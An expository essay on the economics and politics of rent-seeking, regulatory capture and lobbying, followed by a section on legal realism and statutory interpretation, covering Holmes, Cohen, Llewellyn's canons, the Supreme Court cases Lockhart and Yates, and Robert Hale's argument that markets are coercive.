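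Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) considered what companies would do to win the monopoly profit. If the licence is worth $2,500 a day, five companies might each spend $500 a day on lawyers and lobbyists to get it. Only one succeeds, but all five use up skilled work that could have produced something useful. The loss to society is then the full $3,750. Theft is similar because, although it only moves property from one person to another, thieves spend time on burglary and householders spend money on locks.

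This also suggested why monopolies looked harmless in the statistics. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, gives the example of a firm that spends $99 to get a monopoly worth $100, so proper accounts show a profit of only $1. He recalls that three journals rejected the 1967 paper. Two said it was wrong, and the third, in a letter signed by George Stigler, said its ideas were already well known.

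Anne Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) introduced the term *rent-seeking* for spending resources to win a transfer or privilege from government instead of producing something. A *rent* here is income above what a person or firm could earn elsewhere. Krueger looked at countries where importers needed a government licence. When officials gave out licences in proportion to the size of factories, firms had a reason to build capacity they didn't need. A bribe only moves money, but bribery could still cause waste, because if officials earn a lot from bribes, more people will spend years getting the education that a government job requires.

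Krueger also showed how to measure the waste. Suppose 60 people can handle all of a country's imports, together they earn $900 a day from the licences, and farm workers earn $10 a day. The importers earn $15 each, so farm workers leave to compete for licences until 90 people share the $900, at $10 each. The extra 30 people handle no additional imports, and the $300 of farm work they gave up equals the original rent, which was $900 minus the $600 that 60 people could have earned on farms.

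On this basis she estimated rents at 7.3 per cent of India's national income in 1964, mostly from import licences, and rents from import licences alone at about 15 per cent of Turkey's national product in 1968. In *Rent Seeking in India*, Mohammad and Whalley (1984) counted more kinds of control and estimated rents at 30 to 45 per cent of Indian national product for 1980–81.

These figures measure what people could win, and they equal the waste only if people spend as much competing for the prizes as the prizes are worth. Krueger thought this likely for prizes so large, but she did not observe it. If everyone knows that the ferry licence will go to the mayor's brother, nobody else will apply, so less work is wasted, though riders pay just as much. Krueger saw that this puts governments in an awkward position, because open competition for privileges looks fairer than favouritism but wastes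 more.

A public-interest theory predicts that a privilege costs the public only what the rule itself costs. Rent-seeking theory adds what applicants spend trying to win the privilege, including those who fail, and predicts that this spending rises with the privilege's value.

### Regulation as something industries buy

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulated industry steers the content or enforcement of regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave an early account in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), which describes agencies as going through something like ageing. In his account, an agency starts after a scandal, when the public is angry enough to get a law passed. The young agency is keen but inexperienced, and faces an industry with good lawyers. The public then loses interest, and the agency, which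 now hears from hardly anyone except the industry, comes to see its job as keeping the industry healthy. In old age it mostly defends existing arrangements. The theory predicts that an agency will favour its industry more as it gets older, even if its statute never changes.

Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He thought many agencies had served the industry they regulated from the start, and that criticising the federal transport regulator for favouring the railways made no more sense than criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries.

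In this model, industries are the buyers. They want four things from government: cash, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back substitutes for their product, and fixed prices. Cash is the most obvious but often not the best, because a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share. Stigler used this to explain American quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year even though the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. The quotas went to existing refiners, who might have had to share a subsidy with new ones.

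Political parties sell laws in return for votes and resources, which an industry can supply through campaign money, fund-raising or jobs for party workers. Voters can't choose a policy on oil separately from one on airports or farming. A legislator who refuses ten industries therefore makes ten determined enemies, while most of the people who benefit from the refusals never find out. A favour is also worth more if it lasts, and William Landes and Richard Posner later argued that independent courts help such bargains last.

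Stigler's example of trucking illustrates how his predictions differ from those of a public-interest theory. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks. If the limits were meant to protect roads, they should have been stricter where roads were poor, and Stigler found that they were. But they were also stricter where railways carried goods over short distances and so were most exposed to competition from trucks, and looser where many farmers owned trucks. Although equally heavy trucks do the same damage to a road, Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one railway station and 7,000 pounds on those that served two or more and could therefore compete with the trains.

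His evidence on occupational licences was weaker. He expected large and urban occupations to win licensing laws earlier, but more than half of his statistical estimates were too imprecise to support this. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) thought the economists' version of capture was the most promising theory available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it.

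### Why the industry doesn't get everything

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, argued in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) that the need for political support limits how much the winning group can take. A regulator wants support from both the ferry company, which likes profit, and riders, who like low prices. If the company had bought its regulator, the price would be $15. But raising the price from $14 to $15 brings the company only $100 more and costs riders $550, so even a regulator who cares little about riders may stop at $14.

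Suppose the regulator gains twice as much support from a dollar of company profit as it loses from a dollar of riders' losses, because the company is better organised. Raising the price from $12 to $13 adds $500 of profit, which counts as $1,000, while riders lose $750, so the regulator allows it. Raising it to $14 would add another $300 of profit, which counts as $600, but riders would lose another $650, so the regulator refuses. The price stays at $13, between the competitive and monopoly levels.

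Peltzman's model predicts that regulators will favour producers more in a recession and consumers more in a boom, which spreads gains and losses between them. It also predicts regulation in industries that would otherwise be nearly competitive, such as farming, or nearly monopolistic, such as electricity, because one side gains most from a price change there. A public-interest theory can explain the regulation of electricity more easily than price supports for wheat.

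Gary Becker, also at Chicago, focused more on the pressure groups than on the regulator. In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), he argued that waste weakens the groups that receive favours and strengthens those that pay for them. At a price of $11, riders lose about $1.06 for each dollar the company gains. At $15, they lose $1.50. As the favour grows, the company gains less from each dollar riders lose, and riders have more reason to resist. Becker therefore expected political competition to limit the most wasteful policies. He also expected governments to correct some market failures, because when a policy's benefits exceed its costs, its supporters have more to gain than its opponents have to lose. A public-interest theory also predicts such corrections, but not that the same government will favour groups that are good at applying pressure.

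Becker's argument does not easily explain Stigler's oil quotas, since on Stigler's figures a cash payment would have satisfied the industry at half the cost. The argument works best when the losers know what they are losing. Few drivers would have known how much the quotas added to the price of petrol, but newspapers would have reported a $2.5 billion payment to the oil companies. Competition between groups also does not give everyone an equal say. Olson's migrant farm workers exert little political pressure, so a policy can do them great harm without meeting much resistance.

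Regulation can also favour established firms that did not ask for it. According to the Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman later pointed out that large drug companies can afford to prove a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, similarly put small banks at a disadvantage. These rules may still be worth having.

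### Capture without a bargain

In all these models, somebody offers the official something. In a 2014 essay on the financial crisis, the legal scholar James Kwak described *cultural capture*, in which officials come to share the industry's outlook without any exchange. He argued that this happens because officials adopt the views of people they see as their own kind, people whose status they respect, and people they know. A bank regulator who studied finance alongside bankers and meets them every week may sincerely believe that what is good for banks is good for the economy.

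Kwak expected this to matter most where questions are technical and the evidence doesn't settle them, as with complex financial products before 2008. If he is right, banning campaign gifts and industry jobs for former officials would leave much of the industry's influence in place. Stigler's theory implies that the ban should weaken that influence, at least until the industry finds another way to pay officials. A public-interest theory predicts that officials will follow the better argument, whether or not they went to university with the person making it.

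Cultural capture is hard to prove because an official persuaded by the industry's good arguments looks much the same as one who has absorbed its assumptions. Evidence of capture would have to include something that the quality of the arguments can't explain, such as officials accepting a claim from a banker but rejecting the same claim, backed by the same evidence, from a consumer group.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the book that contains Kwak's essay, also distinguishes capture by severity and direction. Under *strong capture*, the public would be better off without the regulation, while under *weak capture* the industry takes some of the benefit but the regulation is still worth keeping. Stigler mostly had in mind rules that an industry wants because they keep competitors out, but in *corrosive capture* the industry wants fewer rules or weaker enforcement. A captured agency may therefore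 regulate too much or too little, and abolishing it could help the public in the first case but give the industry what it wanted in the second.

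## How much law do lobbying and capture actually buy?

In 1972 Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. If companies can buy laws worth billions, as the theories of rent-seeking and capture suggest, they ought to be spending billions to get them. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder found the same puzzle thirty years later in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2002). Defence contractors and people connected with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, about a cent for every $100 of the roughly $134 billion the government spent on defence contracts. Legal limits on donations don't explain the small sums. Companies and unions give to candidates through funds called political action committees (PACs), and only 4 per cent of PAC gifts came near the maximum. Of the 500 largest companies, 40 per cent had no PAC.

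Political contributions may sometimes win an industry far more money than it gives. The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that the 1985 sugar subsidy, which survived by 267 votes to 146, would have lost by 203 to 210 without the sugar industry's contributions. The industry gave $192,000 and kept a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. Such bargains are probably uncommon, though, because other industries would rush to make them if they were common, and most companies don't.

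Ansolabehere and his colleagues think contributions buy very little. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress, and in three out of four estimates the money had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes against the donor's interests. Many of the remaining estimates are doubtful because groups give to legislators who already agree with them. They also did their own analysis of members' votes on bills that mattered to the US Chamber of Commerce between 1978 and 1994. An extra $60,000 from company PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points in a member's score out of 100, while a change of party was associated with a change of more than 30. When they compared each member only with the same member in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

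They argue that most donors give for the same reasons people give to charity. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion that candidates and parties raised for the 2000 elections, at an average of $115 each. Corporate leaders seem to be more calculating. Teso (2025), in *Influence-Seeking in U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior*, followed the donations of 401,557 corporate leaders over two decades and found that they gave 11 per cent more to a politician who joined a committee dealing with their company's business. Enthusiasm alone wouldn't explain that increase, so the donors evidently hoped for influence, though this doesn't show that they got any.

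### The return on a tax holiday

Companies spend more on lobbying than on campaign contributions. The best-known estimate of the return on lobbying concerns the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004, which let companies bring foreign profits home for one year at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of the usual 35. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, calculated that firms that lobbied for this provision saved more than $220 in tax for every $1 they spent. The drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

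This calculation counts the whole saving as a return on lobbying, even though a company with foreign profits could use the tax holiday without having lobbied. Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, tried to isolate the effect of extra lobbying. For the median firm, another $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million less tax. That return is still remarkable, but it is about a seventh of the original figure.

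Both estimates also come from the successful campaign for the tax holiday, so they may overstate what lobbying usually returns. Mazza told the Monitor that nobody knew whether the return was typical, because researchers can rarely put a figure on what lobbying brings in.

Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009), in *Lobbying and Taxes*, avoided this problem by looking at all American firms that publish their accounts. Firms that spent more on lobbying in one year paid a smaller share of their profits in tax the next. For the average firm that lobbied, a 1 per cent increase in spending went with a tax rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. This can hold only for small changes, since otherwise a firm that doubled its lobbying would have a negative tax rate. Some of the link may have another cause, since a firm planning a big factory might lobby about investment credits and then pay less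 tax because it built the factory. Richter and his colleagues thought the total cost to the government was modest.

### Small odds and large prizes

In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2015), the economist Karam Kang estimated how often lobbying changes the outcome, including cases where it fails. Kang collected 538 energy policies from 445 bills before Congress in 2007 and 2008. A policy here is the part of a bill that deals with one issue, and it may move from one bill to another. For example, a tax credit for solar power failed in an energy bill and then became law as part of the 2008 bank bailout. Congress enacted 45 of the 538 policies.

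Kang found that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points on average. Yet the energy industries earned average returns of 137 to 152 per cent on what they spent.

The two findings are compatible because so much money is at stake. Suppose a bill would cost coal companies $800 million and they spend $300,000 fighting it, which is close to Kang's averages for coal. If this reduces the bill's chance of passing by 0.09 percentage points, it saves them $720,000 on average. That is $420,000 more than they spent, a return of 140 per cent. The lobbying is therefore worthwhile for the companies even though it makes no difference to the law in about 999 cases out of 1,000.

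From the public's side, the effect looks tiny. At least one of the energy industries lobbied on 460 of the policies, and lobbying changed each one's chance of enactment by an average of 0.05 percentage points. In total, that amounts to changing the outcome of about a quarter of one policy, or about two policies at the top of Kang's range of uncertainty.

Kang's model also suggests an answer to Tullock, because each additional dollar of lobbying has less effect than the last. By her estimate, a group fighting a policy alone could reduce its chance of passing by up to 0.12 percentage points with $1,000 and by up to 1.2 points with $3 million, so 3,000 times the money has only ten times the effect. A company can therefore earn a high average return on its lobbying and still have no reason to spend more.

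This answer follows partly from how Kang estimated spending. Companies don't report how much they spend on each policy, so she inferred it by assuming that they spend until another dollar would bring back only a dollar. If they lobby out of habit, or because their lobbyists are good at selling lobbying, the returns could be lower. But her estimates of the policies' value look reasonable, at least for renewable energy. She put the average value of a policy to that industry at $770 million, while the energy policies that listed a sum for Congress to spend, many of them for renewables, averaged $736 million.

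The figures also leave out another important form of agenda control, the influence that people without a vote have over which bills are introduced. Kang took the list of proposals as given, so her method can't detect a bill that a lobbyist got someone to introduce, or one that nobody introduced because the oil industry would have fought it. In an article for the London School of Economics, she warned that banning lobbying might still change the law a good deal.

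### Ninety-eight issues

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues across industries for four years. The researchers chose the issues by asking randomly selected Washington lobbyists what they were working on, then interviewed the people on every side. Sixty per cent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure.

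Telephone companies campaigned against a 3 per cent federal tax on phone bills, which Congress had introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly a hundred groups, including consumer organisations, wanted to abolish the tax, and nobody organised to defend it. The House voted for repeal in 2000 with only two members against, but the Senate had other priorities and ran out of time. By the following year, the budget surplus that would have paid for the repeal had gone.

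Heavy lobbying by one side also tends to draw lobbying from the other. When banks lobby hard for something that hurts credit unions, the credit unions lobby against it. Rich groups often recruit poorer allies to make a cause look respectable. Since allies win or lose together, these alliances weaken any link between a group's wealth and its success.

Most of the campaigns aimed to change existing law, which earlier lobbying had already shaped. When most attempts at change fail, groups that won their privileges long ago benefit. So Baumgartner's result is good evidence that a rich group can't get a new law whenever it wants one, but it doesn't show that existing law is free of bias. Four years may also be too short to measure how often campaigns succeed. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, noted that more of the policies had changed after four years than after two, and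 suggested that a longer study might have found most campaigns succeeding.

Some of the same researchers later compared issues with and without opposition. Marie Hojnacki and three colleagues reported on Good Authority, a political science website, that business and citizen groups did equally well against opponents. When no one opposed it, business often won, as when it got the Army more helicopters. Officials were more likely to ignore unopposed citizen groups, such as those that wanted changes to criminal justice. Hojnacki and her colleagues suspect that business picks easier issues, and that it can afford to pursue many small ones while citizen groups save their money for the biggest fights. A Cato Institute review of Baumgartner's book highlighted its finding that the problems of the poor were missing from Congress's agenda.

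### Drafts that few people read

If business does best when nobody opposes it, its influence should be greatest on the technical detail of regulations and the wording of minor bills. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 of the public comments on them between 1994 and 2001. Agencies changed their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction others wanted. The effect was stronger when business supplied a larger share of the comments. This weakens the defence that everyone can help shape regulation by commenting, though business commenters may sometimes have persuaded officials because they knew more about how a rule would work.

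Officials can also resist pressure. The Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy* describes Rachel Potter's finding that agencies facing pressure write more complicated rules and set shorter comment periods. This may frustrate lobbyists, but it also makes it harder for ordinary people to comment.

Lobbying's influence is easier to trace in state legislatures, where legislators sometimes copy bills that interest groups have written. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that promotes pro-business laws, writes model bills for state legislators to introduce as their own. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, by Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, describes how to trace them by comparing nearly 1,000 leaked proposals with every bill that state legislatures considered from 1995 to 2013. Later comparisons covered more organisations, including think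 tanks. In the eight years to 2019, American legislators introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation, about one in a hundred of the bills compared. More than 2,100 of the copied bills became law.

A copied bill proves who wrote the words, but the legislature might have passed something similar anyway. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, found that legislators relied on ALEC most when they had little time or staff and already sympathised with business. ALEC seems to have saved these legislators work more than it changed their minds. However, an article on the LSE's American politics blog (2015) reports that Mary Kroeger found legislators with more experience and resources were more likely to introduce model bills. Both findings could be right if experienced, well-resourced legislators introduce the bills and understaffed legislatures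 pass them.

Experiments support the idea that lobbyists don't easily change minds. For *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The lobbyists briefed randomly chosen legislators on a bill or budget item, and the researchers compared how often briefed and unbriefed legislators then sponsored the bill or publicly supported the item. Across four experiments and more than 2,000 observations, the briefings made no detectable difference. But when a member of the legislature's own staff gave legislators the same information about bills to help veterans, support rose by about 4 percentage points, so legislators apparently discount what a lobbyist tells them. The experiments covered only bills and budget items that others had already drafted, so they can't measure the help that Hertel-Fernandez described.

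If lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, lobbying may distort votes less than people fear. *Lobbying and Legislative Representation* (Serlin and You, 2025) compared the positions of lobbying groups, members of Congress and voters on the environment, health care, immigration and trade. Conservative groups tended to lobby members from conservative districts, and lobbying moved members' votes slightly towards opinion in their districts. One weakness is that Serlin and You inferred who lobbied each member from lobbyists' campaign donations, because members don't have to disclose it. According to Serlin and You, an earlier study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that economic elites and business groups had substantial influence on national policy, while average citizens had little or no independent influence. Even if legislators vote as their districts would like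 on every bill, the bills that poorer voters most want may never reach them.

Researchers have begun to measure this kind of silence. *Campaign contributions and legislative behavior* (Parmigiani 2025) found that members of Congress whose donations were more concentrated sponsored fewer bills and made fewer speeches. Members who do little may attract fewer donors, so the correlation doesn't show that donors discouraged them from acting. But the paper covers the early stage of lawmaking that Kang's study had to leave out.

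### What would prove capture

In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued that scholars accused agencies of capture too readily. They wanted anyone alleging capture to say what the public interest required, specifically enough for others to dispute it. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately sought the change and was effective enough to have plausibly caused it.

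The tax holiday comes close to meeting this standard. Congress presented it as a way to create jobs, so jobs are a fair measure of the public interest. The economists Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes found that companies paid most of the money to shareholders and did not increase employment or investment at home. Lobbying reports show that the companies pushed for the law. It is uncertain whether their lobbying caused it to pass, because a Congress that liked tax cuts might have passed one without being asked.

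Yackee and Yackee's study has a different gap. It shows that rules changed after businesses commented on them, but it doesn't establish what the rules should have been. If a chemical company points out that a draft rule requires equipment that doesn't exist, and the agency corrects the mistake, the company has influenced the rule without capturing the agency.

Most accusations of capture fail because they infer a rule's origin from its content. Carpenter's work on drug regulation shows how that inference can go wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration tends to approve large companies' products sooner. Favouritism could explain this, but so could caution, since a cautious agency would move faster with companies it knew well.

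### Industries that lost their protection

Concentrated interests sometimes lose, as American airlines and truckers did when Congress took away their protection. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines from 1938, controlled fares and let no new company become a major airline for forty years. Most of the big airlines wanted to keep this arrangement, but Congress began dismantling it in 1978. In 1980 it opened trucking to competition over the objections of the trucking companies and the drivers' union.

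Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk argued in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985) that ideas had mattered more than industry interests in bringing about deregulation. Economists of the left and right agreed that regulation kept prices up, inflation made voters care about prices, and politicians as different as Edward Kennedy and Gerald Ford saw that they could get credit for reform. Sam Peltzman replied in 1989 that the airlines had less to defend than it seemed. Because they could not compete on price, they had offered more flights with more empty seats, until the extra costs used up most of what they gained from regulation. But Peltzman admitted that this explanation didn't fit trucking, where companies and drivers were still doing well out of regulation when Congress ended it.

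The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained such cases better. He agreed that it matters whether a policy's costs and benefits fall on a few people or many, but pointed out that costs and benefits can vary separately, which allows four kinds of politics.

| Benefits go to | Costs fall on | Wilson's name | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few | Many | Client politics | Limits on sugar imports |
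| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | Car safety rules of 1966 |
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Labour law, with unions against employers |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Social Security pensions |

Stigler's theory fits client politics well. By Olson's logic, the industry should win in entrepreneurial politics, but somebody like Ralph Nader, who campaigned against unsafe cars, rouses the public long enough for a law to pass. Like Bernstein, Wilson didn't think such victories were secure once public interest faded (*Bureaucracy*, 1989, quoted in Devin Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*).

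Some policies are hard to classify. Trucking deregulation helped millions of shoppers a little, which makes it entrepreneurial, but it also saved large manufacturers a lot on freight, and they lobbied for it. Once the outcome is known, it is easy to find a group whose interests seem to explain it.

### Theories that fit anything

Donald Green and Ian Shapiro made a similar complaint in *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994). They argued that scholars who explain politics by self-interest often start with a known result, adjust the theory until it fits, and ignore the cases where it doesn't. Their examples came mostly from work on elections, collective action and legislatures, but capture theory is open to the same charge. A defender of the theory can say that an agency helps its industry because the industry bought it, that it helps consumers because it needs their votes, or that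 Congress abolished it because the industry must have stopped caring.

The charge is fair against people who use the theory this loosely, but less fair to Stigler and Peltzman, who made predictions that could fail. Most of Stigler's predictions about occupational licences lacked clear support, and Peltzman admitted that trucking was a problem for his theory, which it couldn't have been if the theory allowed every outcome.

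### How much influence is too much

The legal scholar Einer Elhauge argued in a 1991 article, "Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?", that to say a group has *too much* influence, one needs some idea of how much it should have. He argued that critics of interest groups usually rely on such a standard without stating or defending it.

Suppose a ban on night flights would be worth $2,000 a year to each of 500 households under a flight path, and would cost each of 50,000 travellers $10 a year. Only the households organise, and the council passes the ban. If fair influence means one person, one vote, the households had far too much of it. If it means that policy should follow the larger total gain, they had about the right amount, because the ban brings them $1 million a year and costs the travellers $500,000. If the ban cost each traveller $30 instead, it would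 do more harm than good, but the lobbying would be the same.

Elhauge's argument means that lobbying figures alone can't settle whether a law lacks consent, though it doesn't excuse the sugar quotas, which fail both standards in the earlier example. Someone who thinks money should have no influence might find even Kang's 0.05 percentage points too much, and Yackee and Yackee's result might be harmless if business comments were usually correct. For the procedural theories, the most relevant standard is probably an equal chance to be heard. By that standard, the most troubling finding is that officials tend to ignore citizen groups even when nobody opposes them.

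Elhauge argued against lawyers who wanted judges to strike down more of the laws that interest groups had won. To do that, judges would have to decide how much influence each group deserved, and he saw no reason to expect a court's answer to be less political than a legislature's.

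## Do judges apply the law or choose policy?

Elhauge's doubt that courts are less political than legislatures has a long history. Nineteenth-century lawyers commonly described judging as deduction, in which a judge finds the rule, finds the facts and draws the conclusion. If that is accurate, judges add nothing of their own, and it hardly matters that American federal judges are unelected. The legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s disagreed because they thought judges' views of policy and fairness decided many disputed cases.

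They took much of this from Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Massachusetts judge who later joined the Supreme Court. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Holmes advised anyone who wanted to understand the law to look at it as a bad man would. A bad man doesn't care about right and wrong, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail, so he needs to know what the courts will do. On this view, a legal duty is only a prediction that a court will make people suffer for doing or failing to do certain things.

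Predicting what courts will do helps a lawyer advise a client, but a judge can't decide a case by predicting his own decision. In a separate account of what judges do, Holmes said he thought logic alone could not settle disputed cases because "You can give any conclusion a logical form." Suppose a singer hires a hall, the hall burns down the day before the concert, and the contract doesn't mention fire. A judge can hold that both sides implicitly agreed to cancel if the hall was destroyed, or that the owner promised a hall and must pay for not providing one. Both arguments are valid. The judge chooses between them based on some belief about how people in the trade behave or who ought to bear such risks.

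Holmes thought judges usually made these choices without noticing. In workplace injury cases, for example, judges told juries that an employer was liable only if he had been negligent, and juries generally found for the injured worker anyway. Holmes saw this as a half-conscious battle over policy, in which judges kept to the traditional limits on liability while much of the public wanted businesses to insure the people they dealt with. He also suspected that fear of socialism among "the comfortable classes" had influenced judges in America and England, and that people who no longer hoped to control legislatures were turning to the courts. This suspicion is a claim about the law's origin, but Holmes gave little evidence for it.

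Holmes wanted judges to weigh social advantage openly, and he said he venerated the law. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, warns against reading later realist ideas back into Holmes, whose taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate his conclusions.

### Reasoning in a circle

Felix Cohen, a legal realist, looked for the choices hidden in legal concepts. In *Transcendental Nonsense and the Functional Approach* (1935), he examined how courts protected trade names such as Palmolive. Courts originally did this to stop sellers from passing off inferior goods as somebody else's. By the 1930s, they were also protecting names when no customer was likely to be confused. They reasoned that a company that makes a name attractive to buyers has created something of value, that a thing of value is property, and that courts should protect property.

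But the name is valuable to the company only if courts stop others from using it. If any company could call its soap Palmolive, the name would be worth no more to one company than a convenient size of bar. A court that refused protection could argue just as well that the name was worthless, and therefore wasn't property and deserved no protection. Cohen concluded that the courts were creating a new kind of wealth and giving it to whoever used a name first. He objected that they had not asked whether this helped shoppers to buy wisely or whether companies needed the reward, though he didn't claim that it was bad policy.

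*Where Is Felix Cohen When We Need Him?* describes another of Cohen's examples, in which New York's highest court had to decide whether someone could sue a Pennsylvania company in New York. The court asked where the corporation was and whether it could be in two places at once, rather than whether it was fair to make companies face such suits. A corporation isn't anywhere in the way that a person is, so the court could answer only by deciding the question of fairness without discussing it.

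A legislature can end such circular reasoning by settling the policy itself, as Congress did for many trade names with a general trademark statute in 1946. Judges then have to interpret the statute.

### A canon for each side

Judges interpret statutes using *canons of construction*, such as the presumption that no phrase is redundant, which congressional drafters say they ignore. Karl Llewellyn, a leading realist, thought lawyers could find a canon for almost any result. His *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons* (1950) lists 28 canons, each paired with an accepted answer. For example, a court must give effect to every word, but it may ignore words that the legislature included by mistake or that contradict the rest of the statute.

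In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court divided over two competing rules for reading statutes. A federal law set a longer minimum sentence for offenders with an earlier state conviction concerning "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor or ward". Lockhart's earlier conviction was for abusing an adult, so his sentence depended on whether "involving a minor or ward" applied to all three crimes or only to the third. LawProse's *Last-Antecedent Canon vs. Series-Qualifier Canon* explains both rules. The majority followed the last-antecedent canon, under which a qualifying phrase applies only to what comes just before it, so Lockhart's conviction counted. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought the phrase applied to the whole list, as it would under the series-qualifier canon, so his conviction shouldn't count. She added that courts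 should resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

A year earlier, the Court had considered whether a fisherman who threw undersized fish overboard to hide them from the authorities had broken a law against destroying evidence, which covered "any record, document, or tangible object". Kagan (2015), in *Yates v. United States*, thought the fish were clearly covered, because a tangible object is anything that people can touch. She lost by one vote to justices who relied on the canon that general words at the end of a list cover only things like those already listed, so the object had to resemble a record or document. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that "a fish does not spring to mind", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Is a fish a 'tangible object'?*

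The justices did not divide by party in either case. Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor, both appointed by Barack Obama, wrote opposing opinions in *Lockhart*, and three Republican appointees joined Kagan's dissent in the fish case. So judges don't always split along party lines when the canons leave them a choice.

The law professor Sinclair complained that any other discipline would have examined every item on Llewellyn's list closely. Many of the pairs are a rule and its exception, which need not conflict. "Drive on the right, except when overtaking" is clear enough, for example. Llewellyn's exceptions are less helpful because many apply when the statute's purpose or evident sense requires it, and the two sides usually disagree about exactly that.

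Mendelson notes in *Change, Creation, and Unpredictability in Statutory Interpretation* that some scholars defend canons because they make interpretation more predictable. In *Dueling Canons*, Krishnakumar (2016) studied how often Roberts Court justices used the same tool in the majority and the dissent to reach opposite results. The justices did this extensively with the meaning of the text, but much less with legislative history or purpose. This is awkward for textualists, who distrust history and purpose because judges can manipulate them. Krishnakumar also found that canons did not seem able to make justices vote against their ideology.

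### Why no market is neutral

In April 1923 the Supreme Court struck down a minimum wage for women in Washington, D.C., because it interfered with freedom of contract. The Court assumed that workers and employers had been bargaining freely until the government stepped in. Five months later, the lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued against this assumption in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), a review of a textbook by Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver believed that a government that mostly protected property and enforced contracts would coerce people very little.

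Hale argued that the state does more when it protects property than stop people from using force against owners, which was all Carver thought it did. The law also forbids a hungry man to quietly pick up someone else's apple, though he uses no force. It makes everybody except the owner leave the apple alone. The owner can lift this ban for anyone he chooses and can charge for doing so, which lets him use the state's force in bargaining.

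Hale then considered a man who owns nothing. No law forbids him to eat, but property law forbids him to eat any food that exists, because all of it belongs to someone else. He can't grow food or make goods to sell because other people own the land and machines. Owners are unlikely to let him use any of these for free, so he has to accept some employer's terms. Hale concluded that the law itself "coerces him into wage-work under penalty of starvation".

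Workers can also exert pressure by refusing to work, and customers by refusing to hand over their money. Hale argued that if an employer pays more than workers need to live on, and isn't simply being generous, he does so because he fears they will leave, so high wages are coerced too. In his view, each person's income is what others pay to stop him from using his means of pressure, many of which come from the law.

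Suppose a worker adds $100 a day to a factory's income, and he and the factory always settle on a wage halfway between $100 and what he could get elsewhere. If he could make $40 a day from common land, his wage will be $70. If the legislature lets a landlord fence off the common, leaving him no other income, his wage falls to $50. If it later introduces unemployment pay of $20 a day, his wage rises to $60. Neither law sets wages, and the worker signs a voluntary contract each time.

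If Hale is right, state power already shapes a market that has no minimum wage, and a court that strikes down a minimum wage is choosing one set of coercive rules over another rather than leaving the market alone. Hale likewise thought that transferring control of a factory from its owner to officials or a union would change who held the power, but not the amount of constraint.

An obvious objection is that Hale stretches the word "coercion", since people normally distinguish a robber's threat from a shopkeeper's offer. Hale replied that this distinction depends on what the speaker has a duty to do. If coercion means threatening to break a legal duty, every legal system forbids it by definition, however harsh its rules. If it means threatening to break a moral duty, people have to decide that a demand is wrong before they can call it coercive, so they can't condemn it for being coercive.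 Hale therefore used the word without moral judgement, and warned that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it."

Some of his admirers forget this warning. According to *Are Markets Coercive?*, scholars in the left-wing Law and Political Economy movement and conservatives such as Sohrab Ahmari both use Hale's argument to condemn capitalism. But if all economic systems are coercive, coercion alone is no reason to prefer one to another. Hale himself accepted that many inequalities benefit other people by encouraging production.

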